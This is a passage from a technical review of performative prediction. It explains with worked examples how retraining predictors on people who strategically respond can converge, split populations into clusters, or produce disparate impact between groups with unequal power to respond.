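# Polarization and disparate impact from retraining predictors on people who respond to them

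## What happens when a predictor is retrained on people who respond to it

Lenders, schools, employers and online platforms use statistical models to predict what people will do, and people often change their behavior in response. A lender, for example, might retrain its credit model once a year. It fits the model to records of past loans, which show facts about each borrower (income, number of open credit lines, share of available credit in use) and whether the borrower defaulted. It then uses the model to decide who gets a loan. Applicants work out roughly what improves their chances, and some pay down a card or close an account before they apply. The next year's records therefore include people who adjusted to the old model. The lender fits a new model to those records, and applicants adjust again.

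*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) sets out a general theory of such loops, in which the deployed model changes the data it predicts. The data may change because applicants tidy up their finances, or because of the lender's own decisions. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Other predictions make the predicted outcome less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, gives the example of a hospital model that flags patients likely to be readmitted, who then receive follow-up care that keeps them out of hospital.

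Most of the theory is about whether the cycle of retraining and response stabilizes. How different groups of people fare during this process, and whether all of them are still in the data at the end, are separate questions.

### Loss, response and retraining

The numbers θ define a model, and z = (x, y) is one person's record, with features x and outcome y. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on that record, for instance by the squared gap between prediction and outcome. Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of model θ over a population with distribution D. Ordinary machine learning treats D as fixed, but in performative prediction it depends on the model, so D(θ) is the distribution of the population that appears once θ is in use. Researchers call this function the distribution map, though "response map" is plainer.

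For the lender, Perdomo and colleagues derive a response map from self-interest. Each applicant chooses new features x′ to lower the predicted risk of default, with a penalty of ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε) for changing them. The best choice is x′ = x − εθ for the features the applicant can change. This is a simple case of strategic response, and ε measures how easily applicants can change their features. The model moves every applicant the same distance in the same direction, although some real applicants can change their features more easily than others.

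Repeated retraining, or repeated risk minimization, is then the rule

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes Risk(θ, D(θₜ)).

Each new model is the best fit to the data that the previous model produced. A stable point is a model θ_S that minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ_S)), so refitting returns the same model. The performative optimum θ_O minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ)), where the data change with each candidate model. It has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data it produces.

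In a coin-tossing example from Perdomo and colleagues, the stable point differs from the optimum. A feature X is either +1 or −1, the chance of heads is ½ + μX + εθX, and the model predicts ½ + θX. The stable point is θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimum is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, a model fitted before anyone responds has θ = 0.2, and retraining moves θ to 0.24, then 0.248, and on towards 0.25. The optimum is 0.333, where the average squared loss is 0.183, compared with 0.188 at the stable point. Predictions at the optimum are more extreme than the true chances, but they also push the coins further from even chances, which makes the tosses easier to predict.

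Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, call this second route to low loss "steering" and distinguish it from "learning", which means fitting current conditions well. They compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data at a stable point contain nothing that counts against the model. This makes stability easy to check by collecting data, refitting the model, and seeing whether it changes. Checking optimality would require knowing how people would respond to undeployed models.

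### When retraining settles down

The 2020 theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives three conditions.

- The loss is γ-strongly convex in θ. It curves upward at least as sharply as a bowl of curvature γ, so every dataset has a single, clearly best model.
- The loss is β-smooth. Its gradient with respect to θ changes by at most β for each unit of change in the record or in the model.
- The response is ε-sensitive: W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖. W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.

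If ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point, and after t rounds

‖θₜ − θ_S‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵗ ‖θ₀ − θ_S‖.

If the deployed model changes by a distance d, the data shift by at most εd, which in turn moves the best-fitting model by at most (β/γ)εd. When εβ/γ is below one, each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most that ratio. If the ratio is one half, ten rounds cut the distance about a thousandfold, which would take ten years for a lender that retrains annually.

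Retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions does not hold. For example, if the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½ and 1 whenever it is lower, retraining alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever, and no stable point exists. When the response is mild, the stable point and the optimum lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L bounds how fast the loss changes with the data. This limits how much a lender loses by settling for the stable point.

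Under the map D(θ), the same model always produces the same population, whatever came before it, but real applicants start each year with the finances they already have. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022) therefore let the new population depend on both the old population and the model: dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ). Their framework can also represent groups that hear about a new model at different speeds. Retraining now has to reach a stable pair, in which the model no longer changes the population and is the best fit to it. The condition for convergence becomes ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, where ε bounds how strongly the new population responds to both the model and the previous population.

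This condition is stricter, and Brown and colleagues show with a one-number example that it has to be. In the example, the next outcome equals 1 + ε times the current outcome + ε times the model, and β = γ. Any ε below 1 would satisfy the memoryless condition, but each step between successive models is 2ε times the last one, so at ε = 0.6 the steps grow by a fifth every round. They also concede that an institution has no clear way to verify that a fixed response rule exists, let alone to measure its sensitivity. In practice, the theorems support plain retraining as a sensible policy if people's response is mild enough.

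### Why convergence does not settle who bears the errors

Every quantity in these theorems is an average over the population. If group s makes up a share pₛ of the people, the risk is the sum of pₛ × Riskₛ over all groups. Retraining minimizes this sum, and a large group with small errors can contribute more to it than a small group with large errors.

In the simplest case, people don't respond to the predictor at all. Suppose 70 percent of people have outcome 1, 30 percent have outcome 0, and the model predicts the same number for everyone. Under squared loss, the best number is 0.7. Retraining reaches it immediately and stays there, and every condition of the theorem holds, but the loss is 0.09 for the larger group and 0.49 for the smaller.

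Retraining can also create an accuracy gap between groups where none existed. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two groups, again 70 and 30 percent of the population. Scores in both groups are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a person is qualified if their original score is at least 0.5, so a cutoff of 0.5 initially makes no mistakes. Then people inflate their scores, the larger group by 0.2 times the cutoff and the smaller by only 0.01 times. Retraining for overall accuracy raises the cutoff until it settles at 0.625, where it again classifies everyone in the larger group correctly. Accuracy in the smaller group falls to 0.88, and all the errors are qualified people who barely inflated their scores and now miss the cutoff.

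### Gaming and improvement

In that example, scores rise but nobody becomes a better borrower. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) uses causality to distinguish improvement from gaming. Improvement changes both the model's classification and the true outcome, which requires changing a feature that causes the outcome, while gaming changes only the classification. An applicant who moves to a better-paid job may become more likely to repay, while one who closes an unused account the week before applying probably does not.

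The effect of retraining depends on whether people's effort raises their true quality or only their scores. Suppose that in Jin and colleagues' example the same effort had raised true quality by as much as it raised the score. A cutoff of 0.5 would have stayed exactly right, so retraining would not have changed it. The gap in errors between the groups would disappear, because the predictor would make no errors in either. But it would approve 60 percent of the larger group and only 50.5 percent of the smaller, because the groups would still differ in how much they could raise their scores.

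Much of the early theory, including the lending model of Perdomo and colleagues, assumes pure gaming. In that model, strategic changes never affect whether someone defaults. Miller, Milli and Hardt warn that classifiers built on this assumption can be too conservative and burden people needlessly. They add that the term "gaming" implies a negative moral judgment. They also cite an argument that people may legitimately have some control over a rule that governs them, even by gaming it.

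In later models, people can both game the predictor and improve. According to *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that a linear scoring rule can lead people who divide their effort rationally to put it into real improvement. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) looks for rules that approve no bad loans and as many good ones as possible, including loans to applicants who become creditworthy because of the rule. It gives an efficient algorithm for a model with discrete options and proves that the problem is NP-hard (no known method solves every case quickly) in its full linear model. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*, a thesis of August 2026, covers the case of two features, one that people can game and one that they can improve,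 and gives algorithms that keep wrongful approvals at or near zero.

A lender that retrains its predictor may be unable to tell whether applicants have changed their risk of default or only their features. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that the lender sees applicants' new features right away but may wait years to learn whether their risk has changed.

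### Three outcomes that "polarization" can blur

Writers use "polarization" for quite different results of retraining, and they show up in different measurements.

One possible outcome is clustering, in which the attributes of a single population separate into two or more groups of similar people. For example, applicants just below a cutoff might work their way above it while those far below give up, leaving few people in between. This can happen without anyone leaving the data and without error rates rising, since two well-separated clusters may be easier for a model to tell apart than one continuous population. Clustering is visible in the shape of the distribution, but an average can hide it.

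Another outcome is that a group's share of the population shrinks towards zero, which Jin and colleagues call polarization. In their example, people in group A have the value 1, people in group B have the value 0, and the groups start at 70 and 30 percent. Each round, the share of the group with the higher loss falls by a tenth of the difference in losses. Group A's share rises from 70 percent to 74, then 79, and passes 99 percent in the fifth round. At the stable point the average loss is zero, because everyone the model served badly has left. The convergence theorems don't cover this example, because an equal split would also be a resting point and any departure from it would grow, but retraining still reaches a stable point.

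The cause in such cases is whether members of a group keep using a system and so remain in its data. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, describe how this could happen with voice assistants. An assistant recognizes non-native speakers less accurately, so they stop using it. The next model then learns only from native speakers, and the others' absence is hard to detect from the remaining data.

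The last is a divergence in error rates, as in the example with the cutoff of 0.625. Both groups stay, their shares remain constant, and neither has to split. This is better described as disparate impact, which means a difference between groups in errors, decisions or burdens that arises without the model being designed to treat them differently.

The term "disparate impact" comes from American employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids job requirements that disproportionately exclude Black applicants and have no demonstrated relation to the work, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Congress wrote the doctrine into statute in 1991. An April 2025 executive order made its enforcement a low priority for federal agencies, and in December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules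 for recipients of federal funds, but these actions could not repeal the 1991 statute. Technical papers use the term more loosely, and a gap in a model's error rates does not by itself establish a legal violation.

### Where the theory stands in 2026

According to the survey by Kehrenberg and colleagues, the field has concentrated on guarantees of convergence. Researchers have extended the original result to models trained on one record at a time, to non-convex losses (with a weaker notion of stability), and to several institutions that share a population. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider repeated retraining practical mainly where samples are easy to obtain, as in a simulation. They also question the assumption that people react to a model's exact parameters, since most people see only its decisions.

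The requirement that people respond only mildly has loosened since. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that the average outcome for a person with features x is s(x) + b·f(x), where f is the deployed prediction, b is the strength of its influence, and s is a "stable signal" that the model does not affect. Retraining under squared loss, with a penalty λ on large predictions, gives

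fₜ₊₁ = (s + b·fₜ)/(1 + λ).

Retraining converges whenever |b| < 1 + λ, so a large enough penalty ensures convergence for any amount of influence. The limit is s/(1 + λ − b), which is the stable signal rescaled.

The result does not guarantee equal treatment, though. Hardt also lets b vary with x, and then the rescaling varies too. For example, if λ = 1 and two kinds of people have the same stable signal, but one has b = 0 and the other has b = 1, the second kind ends up with predictions twice as high. The proof also assumes that deployment never completely removes any type of person from the data.

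The field mostly lacks data on how people respond. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records how a real population reacted to a range of deployed models. An institution observes responses only to the models it used, people can take years to respond, and deploying models to watch people react may be costly or unethical. Most experiments are therefore semi-synthetic simulations that combine real records with an assumed rule for how people respond. It is easier to study settings where a prediction changes only the outcome, such as when a school gives extra help to students with a low predicted chance of graduating.

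## Theory: how one population can split in two

In the lending model of Perdomo and colleagues, every applicant moves the same distance in the same direction, so the population shifts without changing shape. A population can separate into clusters only if people who start close together respond differently. This can happen when everybody wants the same decision but only those close to getting it have much reason to move. It can also happen when people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike.

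### A population and a classifier that change together

Conger, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Distribution Shift of Interacting Agents via Coupled Gradient Flows*, model people who all want the same decision. They use two linked equations, one for the population and one for the classifier. Each person has a score z, and ρ(z) is the density of people at that score. The classifier has a single adjustable number x and approves a person with probability

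q = 1/(1 + exp(x − bz)).

This probability is one half at the cutoff, z = x/b, and b sets how steeply it rises there. The only people who move are those the classifier should refuse, such as borrowers who would default. The people it should approve have a separate distribution, which stays fixed. A higher score doesn't make anyone more likely to repay, so all the movement is gaming.

Conger, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Coupled Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Min-Max and Cooperative Games*, also write the model as a rule for individuals. Over a short time dt, a person's score changes by

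dz = (slope of f₁ + α × slope of log r − slope of W∗ρ) dt + √(2α) dB,

where each slope is a rate of change with z.

- f₁ = −log(1 − q) is the classifier's loss on a person it should refuse. It rises as approval becomes more likely, and people try to increase it. Its slope is bq.
- r is a reference distribution, usually the population's distribution at the start, and α sets the cost of leaving it. If r is normal with mean m and variance s², this term equals −α(z − m)/s², a pull back towards the mean that strengthens with distance.
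- W represents mutual influence, and W∗ρ is the average of W(z − z′) over the scores z′ of the whole population. People draw together if W increases with distance and spread apart if it decreases.
- dB is random noise, which stands for changes in people's circumstances that have nothing to do with the classifier.

The cost and the noise share the constant α because both come from one penalty, α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(ρ/r) over the population. In this model, raising the cost of change therefore also makes change more random.

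The learner moves x in whatever direction reduces its own loss. That loss is the average of f₁ over the people it should refuse, plus the average of −log q over the people it should approve, plus (β/2)(x − x₀)² for moving away from its starting value x₀. Differentiating gives

dx/dt = (mean of q among the unqualified) − (mean of 1 − q among the qualified) − β(x − x₀).

If we ignore the last term, the cutoff rises when the rate of wrongful approvals exceeds the rate of wrongful refusals, and falls when it is lower. If the learner adjusts much faster than people do, x is always the best fit to the current population, which amounts to repeated retraining with no pause between rounds.

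### Why neighbours move apart

The upward push on a person is bq, where b is the steepness of the classifier and q is that person's chance of approval. Someone far below the cutoff has almost no chance of approval, and a slightly higher score would barely change that, so the push is close to zero. The push is b/2 at the cutoff and almost b well above it.

Suppose that α = 1, b = 2, x = 4.5, and the reference distribution is normal with mean 0 and variance 2.25. The cutoff is then 2.25, which is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Without noise or mutual influence, people drift at these speeds:

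| Score | Chance of approval | Upward push | Pull towards 0 | Net drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 | +0.02 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.15 | −0.44 | −0.29 |
| 2.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 1.64 | −1.33 | +0.30 |
| 4.5 | 0.99 | 1.98 | −2.00 | −0.02 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 2.00 | −2.67 | −0.67 |

Push and pull balance at scores of about 0.06, 2.25 and 4.44. The balance at 2.25 is unstable, so a person slightly above it drifts up towards 4.44 and a person slightly below it drifts down towards 0.06.

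This happens because the push can grow faster with z than the pull does. If two people's scores differ by a small amount δ, the person with the higher score gets an extra push of b²q(1 − q)δ, which is largest at the cutoff, where it equals b²δ/4. That person also gets an extra pull of αδ/s². In the example, the extra push at the cutoff is δ and the extra pull is 0.44δ, so small differences near the cutoff grow.

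### The resting distribution

With noise, people don't collect at two exact scores, but the population can still settle into a fixed distribution. For a fixed classifier and no mutual influence, the flow of people stops when f₁ − α log(ρ/r) has the same value at every score. Solving for ρ gives

ρ(z) ∝ r(z) exp(f₁(z, x)/α) = r(z) (1 + exp(bz − x))^(1/α).

In the example, α = 1, so this is r(z) + r(z) exp(2z − 4.5), up to a constant. Multiplying a normal density with mean 0 and variance 2.25 by exp(2z) moves its mean to 2 × 2.25 = 4.5, leaves its variance unchanged, and multiplies its total mass by exp(4.5). The factor exp(−4.5) cancels this change in mass. The resting distribution is therefore an equal mixture of two normal distributions with variance 2.25, centred on 0 and 4.5.

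Before anyone responded, 6.7 percent of these people scored above the cutoff, and the classifier approved about 10 percent of them on average. Afterwards both figures are 50 percent. All of them are still unqualified, so the split separates people who got an undeserved approval from people who didn't. The average score has risen from 0 to 2.25, which lies between the two peaks, where the density is about 36 percent lower than at either peak. Someone who saw only the average would think the typical person had risen exactly to the cutoff.

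The split also depends on where the cutoff is. With the other numbers unchanged, two peaks appear only for cutoffs between about 1.54 and 2.96. A lower cutoff brings most people across, and a higher one leaves most of them near 0. In both cases one peak remains, with a shoulder or a long tail on one side.

The learner can reach an equilibrium in which the population is split. The cutoff of 2.25 is an equilibrium if x₀ = 4.5 and the scores of qualified people are spread symmetrically around 2.25, because the mean rates of wrongful approval and wrongful refusal are then both one half. If qualified people score higher than that, the learner raises the cutoff. Fewer unqualified people then cross it, and the second peak may disappear.

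### What the simulations found

In their main simulations, Conger and colleagues set b = 3, α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, with no mutual influence. The population's distribution starts with one peak and ends with two. They ran the model with a population that responds almost instantly, with a learner that responds instantly, and with both changing at similar speeds.

When the population adapts faster than the learner, many people cross the cutoff at once. The learner then raises the cutoff, and some of them return to the original peak. When the learner adapts faster, the upper peak grows slowly until the system settles. At similar speeds, the upper peak overshoots its final height, but by less than with a fast population. The final distribution is the same in all three cases. Measuring the population before it settles could therefore greatly overestimate the lasting split, particularly if the learner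 updates its model slowly.

The speeds don't affect the end state because the classifier and the unqualified people are playing a zero-sum game. Apart from terms that only one side controls, the people gain exactly what the classifier loses on them. If there were two resting pairs of classifier and distribution, the classifier from one would also have to be the best one for the distribution from the other. Each distribution has only one best classifier, and each classifier has only one resting distribution, so the two pairs would have to be identical. This shows that there is only one resting state, but not that the system always reaches it.

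Conger, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone Multispecies Flows*, extend the theory to games with several populations and several learners whose gains and losses need not cancel. They point out that in these games the relative speeds can change the steady state itself.

The path can also depend on how much data the learner uses. In a variant with mutual attraction, Conger and colleagues had the learner estimate its loss from either 4 or 40 sampled people at a time. The results looked the same for both sample sizes when the learner adjusted gradually, but when it refitted completely at every step, the paths of both the classifier and the population differed visibly between the two sample sizes.

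In another run, the classifier stayed fixed at x = 2.2, although x = 1.5 would have given the lowest initial loss. Its loss was higher at first but ended lower than with retraining, while the population did worse. In the worked example above, fixing x at 6 instead of 4.5 would reduce the share of unqualified people in the upper component from 50 to 18 percent and leave only one peak, but the classifier would refuse more of the qualified people.

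A simulation with two attributes also produced two peaks, so the effect isn't limited to a single score. These 2023 simulations don't use data on real people, but Conger and colleagues later applied the model to loan records and to poverty scores from Colombia.

### A lasting split falls outside the convergence theorems

Conger and colleagues also prove that the population and the classifier converge, but the conditions exclude a lasting split. Their theorems for the competitive case require

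αλ̃ > Λ₁.

λ̃ measures how sharply the reference distribution is peaked. The logarithm of r must curve downward by at least λ̃ everywhere, and for a normal distribution λ̃ = 1/s². Λ₁ is an upper bound on the curvature of f₁ and equals b²/4 for this classifier. The condition therefore requires the pull back towards the reference to always grow faster with distance than the push from the classifier.

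If the condition holds and the learner responds instantly, the population approaches its resting distribution exponentially, at rate αλ̃ − Λ₁. If the population responds instantly instead, the classifier converges exponentially, at a rate of at least β. The 2023 paper left open the case where the learner and the population respond at similar speeds, but Conger and colleagues proved convergence for it in 2024, under the same condition on the population.

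However, the condition also determines the shape of the resting distribution. Without mutual influence, the formula for ρ gives

(log ρ)″ = (log r)″ + f₁″/α ≤ −λ̃ + Λ₁/α < 0.

The density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm curves downward everywhere, so it can have only one peak. Adding the mutual influence that the theorems allow, with a convex W, makes the curvature even more negative. A population that meets the condition may have two peaks for a while, but they can't last. In the worked example, αλ̃ is 0.44 and Λ₁ is 1, so the condition fails.

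For the main simulations, Λ₁ = 9/4 = 2.25 and α = 0.1, so λ̃ would have to exceed 22.5. A normal reference distribution would then need a variance below 0.044 (a standard deviation below 0.21). Conger and colleagues describe theirs only as a scaled normal distribution, but their simulations settle with two peaks, so its variance must have been larger. The theorems and main simulations in the 2023 paper therefore cover different cases.

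The system can converge even when the condition fails. In a 2024 simulation by Conger and colleagues in which two peaks appeared, αλ̃ − Λ₁ was 1 − 1.483 = −0.483, but the system converged. The condition uses the maximum curvature of f₁, and the curvature may be much smaller at most people's scores.

This kind of split requires the two sides to compete. Conger and colleagues also study aligned objectives, as when users and a recommender system both benefit from accurate recommendations. People then try to reduce f₁ instead of increasing it, and the resting density is proportional to r exp(−f₁/α) when there is no mutual influence. Because f₁ is convex, this density is log-concave whenever r is. In their simulation of this case, the moving population separated from the fixed one, which made the two easier to classify, but these populations had different labels from the start.

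### Which assumptions the split depends on

Because people in the model try to increase −log(1 − q), they value every halving of the chance of refusal equally. Going from 1 percent to 0.5 percent is worth as much as going from 50 percent to 25 percent, so people well above the cutoff keep climbing. A real applicant may care only about the chance of approval, q. The push is then bq(1 − q), which fades on both sides of the cutoff and increases with z at a rate of at most about 0.096b². In the worked example that maximum is 0.38, less than the pull's 0.44, so the population would keep a single peak. A steeper classifier or a lower cost could still split it. The two-attribute simulation by Conger and colleagues used a payoff proportional to the approval probability and produced two peaks.

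The penalty for moving is also unusual. It pulls everyone towards the centre of the reference distribution, including people who started far from it. In most models of strategic response, the penalty instead depends on how far people move from their own original features. Suppose that, without noise, each person chooses z to maximize f₁ minus (2/9)(z − z₀)², where z₀ is that person's original score and the other numbers are as before. The best choice satisfies z = z₀ + 4.5q. Everyone who starts above 0 then moves up by between 4.4 and 4.5, everyone who starts below 0 moves by less than 0.06, and nobody ends up between 0.06 and 4.44.

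So the split doesn't depend on the pull towards a common centre. It is even sharper with individual costs, where a tiny difference in starting score determines who crosses.

Mutual attraction can remove the split. If W(z) = z²/2, each person is also pulled towards the population's average with a strength equal to their distance from it. In the worked example, this raises the rate at which the total pull grows with z from 0.44 to 1.44. The push grows at a rate of at most 1, so there is only one peak. Repulsion between people has the opposite effect.

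Noise moves people between the two clusters, so being in the lower one needn't be permanent, even though the peaks themselves stay in place. In the worked example, a person at the lower peak takes about 8 units of time on average to reach the midpoint, and from there is equally likely to reach either peak first. For comparison, without the classifier an initial deviation from the mean would shrink by a factor of e in 2.25 units. Crossings become rarer with less noise or a deeper trough.

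The equation for the density doesn't show whether people are still moving, because a population in which people keep crossing in equal numbers has the same density as one in which everybody has stopped. Records that follow the same people over time could distinguish these cases, but two surveys of different people couldn't.

### Moving towards liked content and away from disliked content

A population can also split when people aren't trying to get a favourable decision. In biased assimilation, people who already lean towards a message move closer to it, and people who lean against it move further away. *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* (He, Bolognani and colleagues, 2025) uses this to model a political party that adjusts its platform to a population whose opinions respond to that platform.

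Each person's opinion is a vector p of length one, with an entry for each issue, and the party's platform is a vector a of length at most one. Their inner product p·a measures agreement. It is positive if the angle between the vectors is less than 90 degrees and negative if the angle is greater. In each round, a person's new opinion is

λp + (1 − λ)p₀ + σ(p·a)a,

rescaled to length one. The starting opinion p₀ keeps some influence if λ is below one, and σ sets the strength of the party's influence. If p·a is positive, the last term adds some of the platform to the person's opinion. If p·a is negative, it subtracts some.

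Dean and Morgenstern (2022) analysed the case λ = 1, in which the starting opinion has no lasting influence. They found, as He and colleagues report, that when the platform is fixed, everyone who starts with positive agreement ends up exactly aligned with it, and everyone who starts with negative agreement ends up exactly opposed. If the platform a has length one, each round divides the tangent of the angle between an opinion and the nearer of a and −a by 1 + σ. For example, with σ = 0.5, two people whose opinions start 80 and 100 degrees from the platform are at about 37 and 143 degrees after five rounds, and about 6 and 174 degrees after ten.

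This effect is weaker when people's starting opinions continue to influence them, which can prevent a gap. For a platform of length one, a gap opens between people who start just on either side of 90 degrees only if λ + σ > 1. When the sum is below 1, a tiny initial difference may grow several times over but remains small. With λ = 0.75 and σ = 0.5, anyone who starts on the favourable side ends at one third of their original angle. A person who starts at 89 degrees ends at about 30, while one who starts at 91 degrees ends at about 150.

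In this model, unlike the noisy model of applicants, people do not cross between sides at random. If the platform never changes, each person's starting opinion determines which side they join.

### How the learner's updates affect the split

In He and colleagues' model, the party chooses a platform to maximize average agreement once opinions have settled. The paper compares three algorithms for choosing it. The simplest one samples current opinions and moves the platform towards their average, which is a gradual form of retraining. The second makes the same kind of update but waits several rounds between updates so that opinions can adjust. He and colleagues' own algorithm adds a correction for how a change in the platform will move people's opinions.

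One experiment used 1,000 simulated people with opinions on 20 issues, all starting within 90 degrees of a common direction, with λ = 0.4 and σ = 0.5. Because λ + σ is only 0.9, the platform can't open a gap between people who start next to each other. Across their case studies, He and colleagues conclude that accounting for the population's response is crucial for fast convergence and better results.

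Average agreement is also a poor measure of polarization. When λ = 1 and the platform has length one, average agreement eventually equals the share of people in favour minus the share opposed, so a value of 0.2 means that 60 percent fully agree and 40 percent fully disagree. In a population with weaker influence, the same value could mean that everyone agrees slightly.

Maximizing average agreement can sometimes unite a population, because winning over opponents raises the average. When λ = 1 and all starting opinions lie within 90 degrees of some platform, a party that adopts and keeps that platform will eventually have everyone's agreement. If opinions point in all directions, every platform leaves some people opposed, and even a party with perfect foresight will split the population.

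The timing of updates can determine the outcome. Suppose λ = 1, σ = 0.5, and there are only two issues, so opinions are directions on a circle. Sixty percent of people start at 0 degrees and 40 percent at 100 degrees, and the party's platform starts at 0 degrees. After one round, the minority has moved only to about 105 degrees. If the party then retrains by adopting the average direction of current opinions, its new platform is at about 38 degrees, which is within 90 degrees of both groups. If it keeps retraining every round, the two groups converge on a common position.

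If the party waits five rounds before each update, the minority has already moved to about 143 degrees. The new platform, at about 41 degrees, is more than 90 degrees from the minority, so they keep moving away. Further retraining every five rounds doesn't bring them back, and the groups end up directly opposed. Average agreement approaches 0.2, compared with 1 when the party retrains every round. Relative speed changes the final state here, whereas it changed only the path in the model of applicants and a classifier.

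This is a stable point, because the average opinion points in the same direction as the platform. A local estimate of how people respond wouldn't move the party away from it, because when the platform turns slightly, each person follows either the platform or its opposite, and the two shares stay the same. No new platform could win over both groups, because two opposite opinions can't both be within 90 degrees of the same platform.

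When starting opinions keep some influence, people can sometimes return, but where they end up may still depend on the party's earlier platforms. Suppose again that λ = 0.75 and σ = 0.5, and that a person's starting opinion is 85 degrees from the party's current platform. The person ends about 28 degrees from that platform if the party has used it from the beginning, but about 148 degrees from it if earlier platforms had already moved the person more than 95 degrees away from it.

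## Theory: groups that differ in their power to respond

Two groups can start with identical scores and still fare differently if one of them finds it easier to respond. Some applicants can pay for exam coaching or open another credit line, while others lack the money or don't know that these steps would help. If a lender or university applies one cutoff to everyone, the same score means different things in the two groups.

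### Opposite errors from one cutoff

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies a single round without retraining. An institution publishes a classifier, and candidates then change their features to pass it. Approval is worth 1 to each candidate, so nobody makes a change that costs more than 1. Any given change costs members of group B at least as much as members of group A. All the changes are gaming, and the institution wants to classify candidates by their original features. It has to use the same rule for both groups, because few institutions are allowed to apply different rules to legally protected groups.

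Suppose that scores in both groups are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that a person is qualified if their original score is at least 0.5. Approval is worth 1 to everyone, and raising a score by 0.1 costs 0.5 in group A and 2 in group B, so members of A will raise their scores by at most 0.2 and members of B by at most 0.05. A cutoff of 0.7 would classify group A perfectly, and a cutoff of 0.55 would classify group B perfectly. A shared cutoff of 0.6 approves everyone in A who started above 0.4 and everyone in B who started above 0.55, so it wrongly approves 10 percent of group A and wrongly refuses 5 percent of group B.

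Hu and colleagues prove that, with any cutoff worth considering, the only possible errors are wrongful approvals in group A and wrongful refusals in group B, provided that the true standard for B is no higher than for A. In the example, these cutoffs lie between 0.55 and 0.7. A cutoff below 0.55 would add wrongful approvals in both groups without preventing any wrongful refusals, and a cutoff above 0.7 would do the reverse. The same pattern holds with several features if costs are linear.

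The choice within that range depends on the sizes of the groups, how their scores are spread, and how much each kind of error harms the institution. In the example, if the groups are equally large and both kinds of error are equally harmful, every cutoff from 0.55 to 0.7 gives the same total error. If each further point takes more effort to gain than the last, the best cutoff is instead the one that suits group A, and if each takes less, it is the one that suits group B. This result assumes that the groups are equally large, that scores are evenly spread, and that raising a score takes group A a fixed fraction of the effort it takes group B.

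### A subsidy that leaves both groups worse off

Hu and colleagues show that trying to help group B by paying part of its costs can hurt its members, because the institution may respond by raising the cutoff.

In their example, the groups are equally large and scores are again spread evenly. The true standard is 0.4 in group A and 0.3 in group B. Raising a score from y to x costs (8√x + x) − (8√y + y) in A and 12√x − 12√y in B. Without a subsidy, the best cutoff is 0.398, which classifies group B perfectly but wrongly approves the members of A who started between 0.272 and 0.4.

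If the institution can subsidize group B, it does best to pay 44 percent of the costs and raise the cutoff to 0.546. It then no longer wrongly approves anyone in group A, but it now wrongly refuses members of B who started between 0.3 and 0.348. Its error rate over both groups falls from 6.4 to 2.4 percent.

The other members of B don't gain either, so no candidate in either group is better off. Someone who starts at 0.35 used to spend 0.47 to reach the cutoff and now spends 0.99, even after the subsidy. Someone who starts at 0.45 used to pass without effort and now spends 0.46.

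The theorem shows only that such cases exist. Hu and colleagues point out that an institution could avoid the harm by offering the subsidy and leaving its standard unchanged. They also find cases in which the institution and both groups would prefer that nobody could change their features.

### The burden on people who are approved

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden as the average cost that a qualified person would have to incur to be approved. Error rates do not measure this burden. The social gap is the difference in burden between two groups.

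If every change costs group B κ times as much as group A, and qualified people in both groups have the same features, then

social gap = (κ − 1) × burden on group A.

A stricter cutoff raises the burden on group A, so it also widens the gap. In the example with cutoffs between 0.55 and 0.7, κ is 4. At a cutoff of 0.6, the burden is 0.05 on group A and 0.2 on group B. At 0.7, the burdens are 0.2 and 0.8, so the gap grows from 0.15 to 0.6.

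Milli and colleagues prove a similar result for groups that can respond equally easily, if qualified people in one group tend to look less qualified on paper. They illustrate it with 301,536 real American credit scores, though they assume how hard it is to raise a score. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so every increase in the cutoff widened the gap between the two groups.

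The burden includes costs that nobody would incur. A person in group B who starts at 0.5 would face a cost of 4 to reach a cutoff of 0.7, and would give up instead. Measured by what qualified people gain from the system after subtracting their costs, group B still does no better than group A, but the gap need not grow with the cutoff, because people who have already given up lose nothing more when it rises. Some of them may stop applying, which would also remove them from the data.

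### Retraining when one group can move further

An institution can retrain without knowing anyone's costs. The earlier example from Jin and colleagues, with 70 percent of people in one group and 30 percent in the other, can illustrate how the institution's cutoff moves from round to round.

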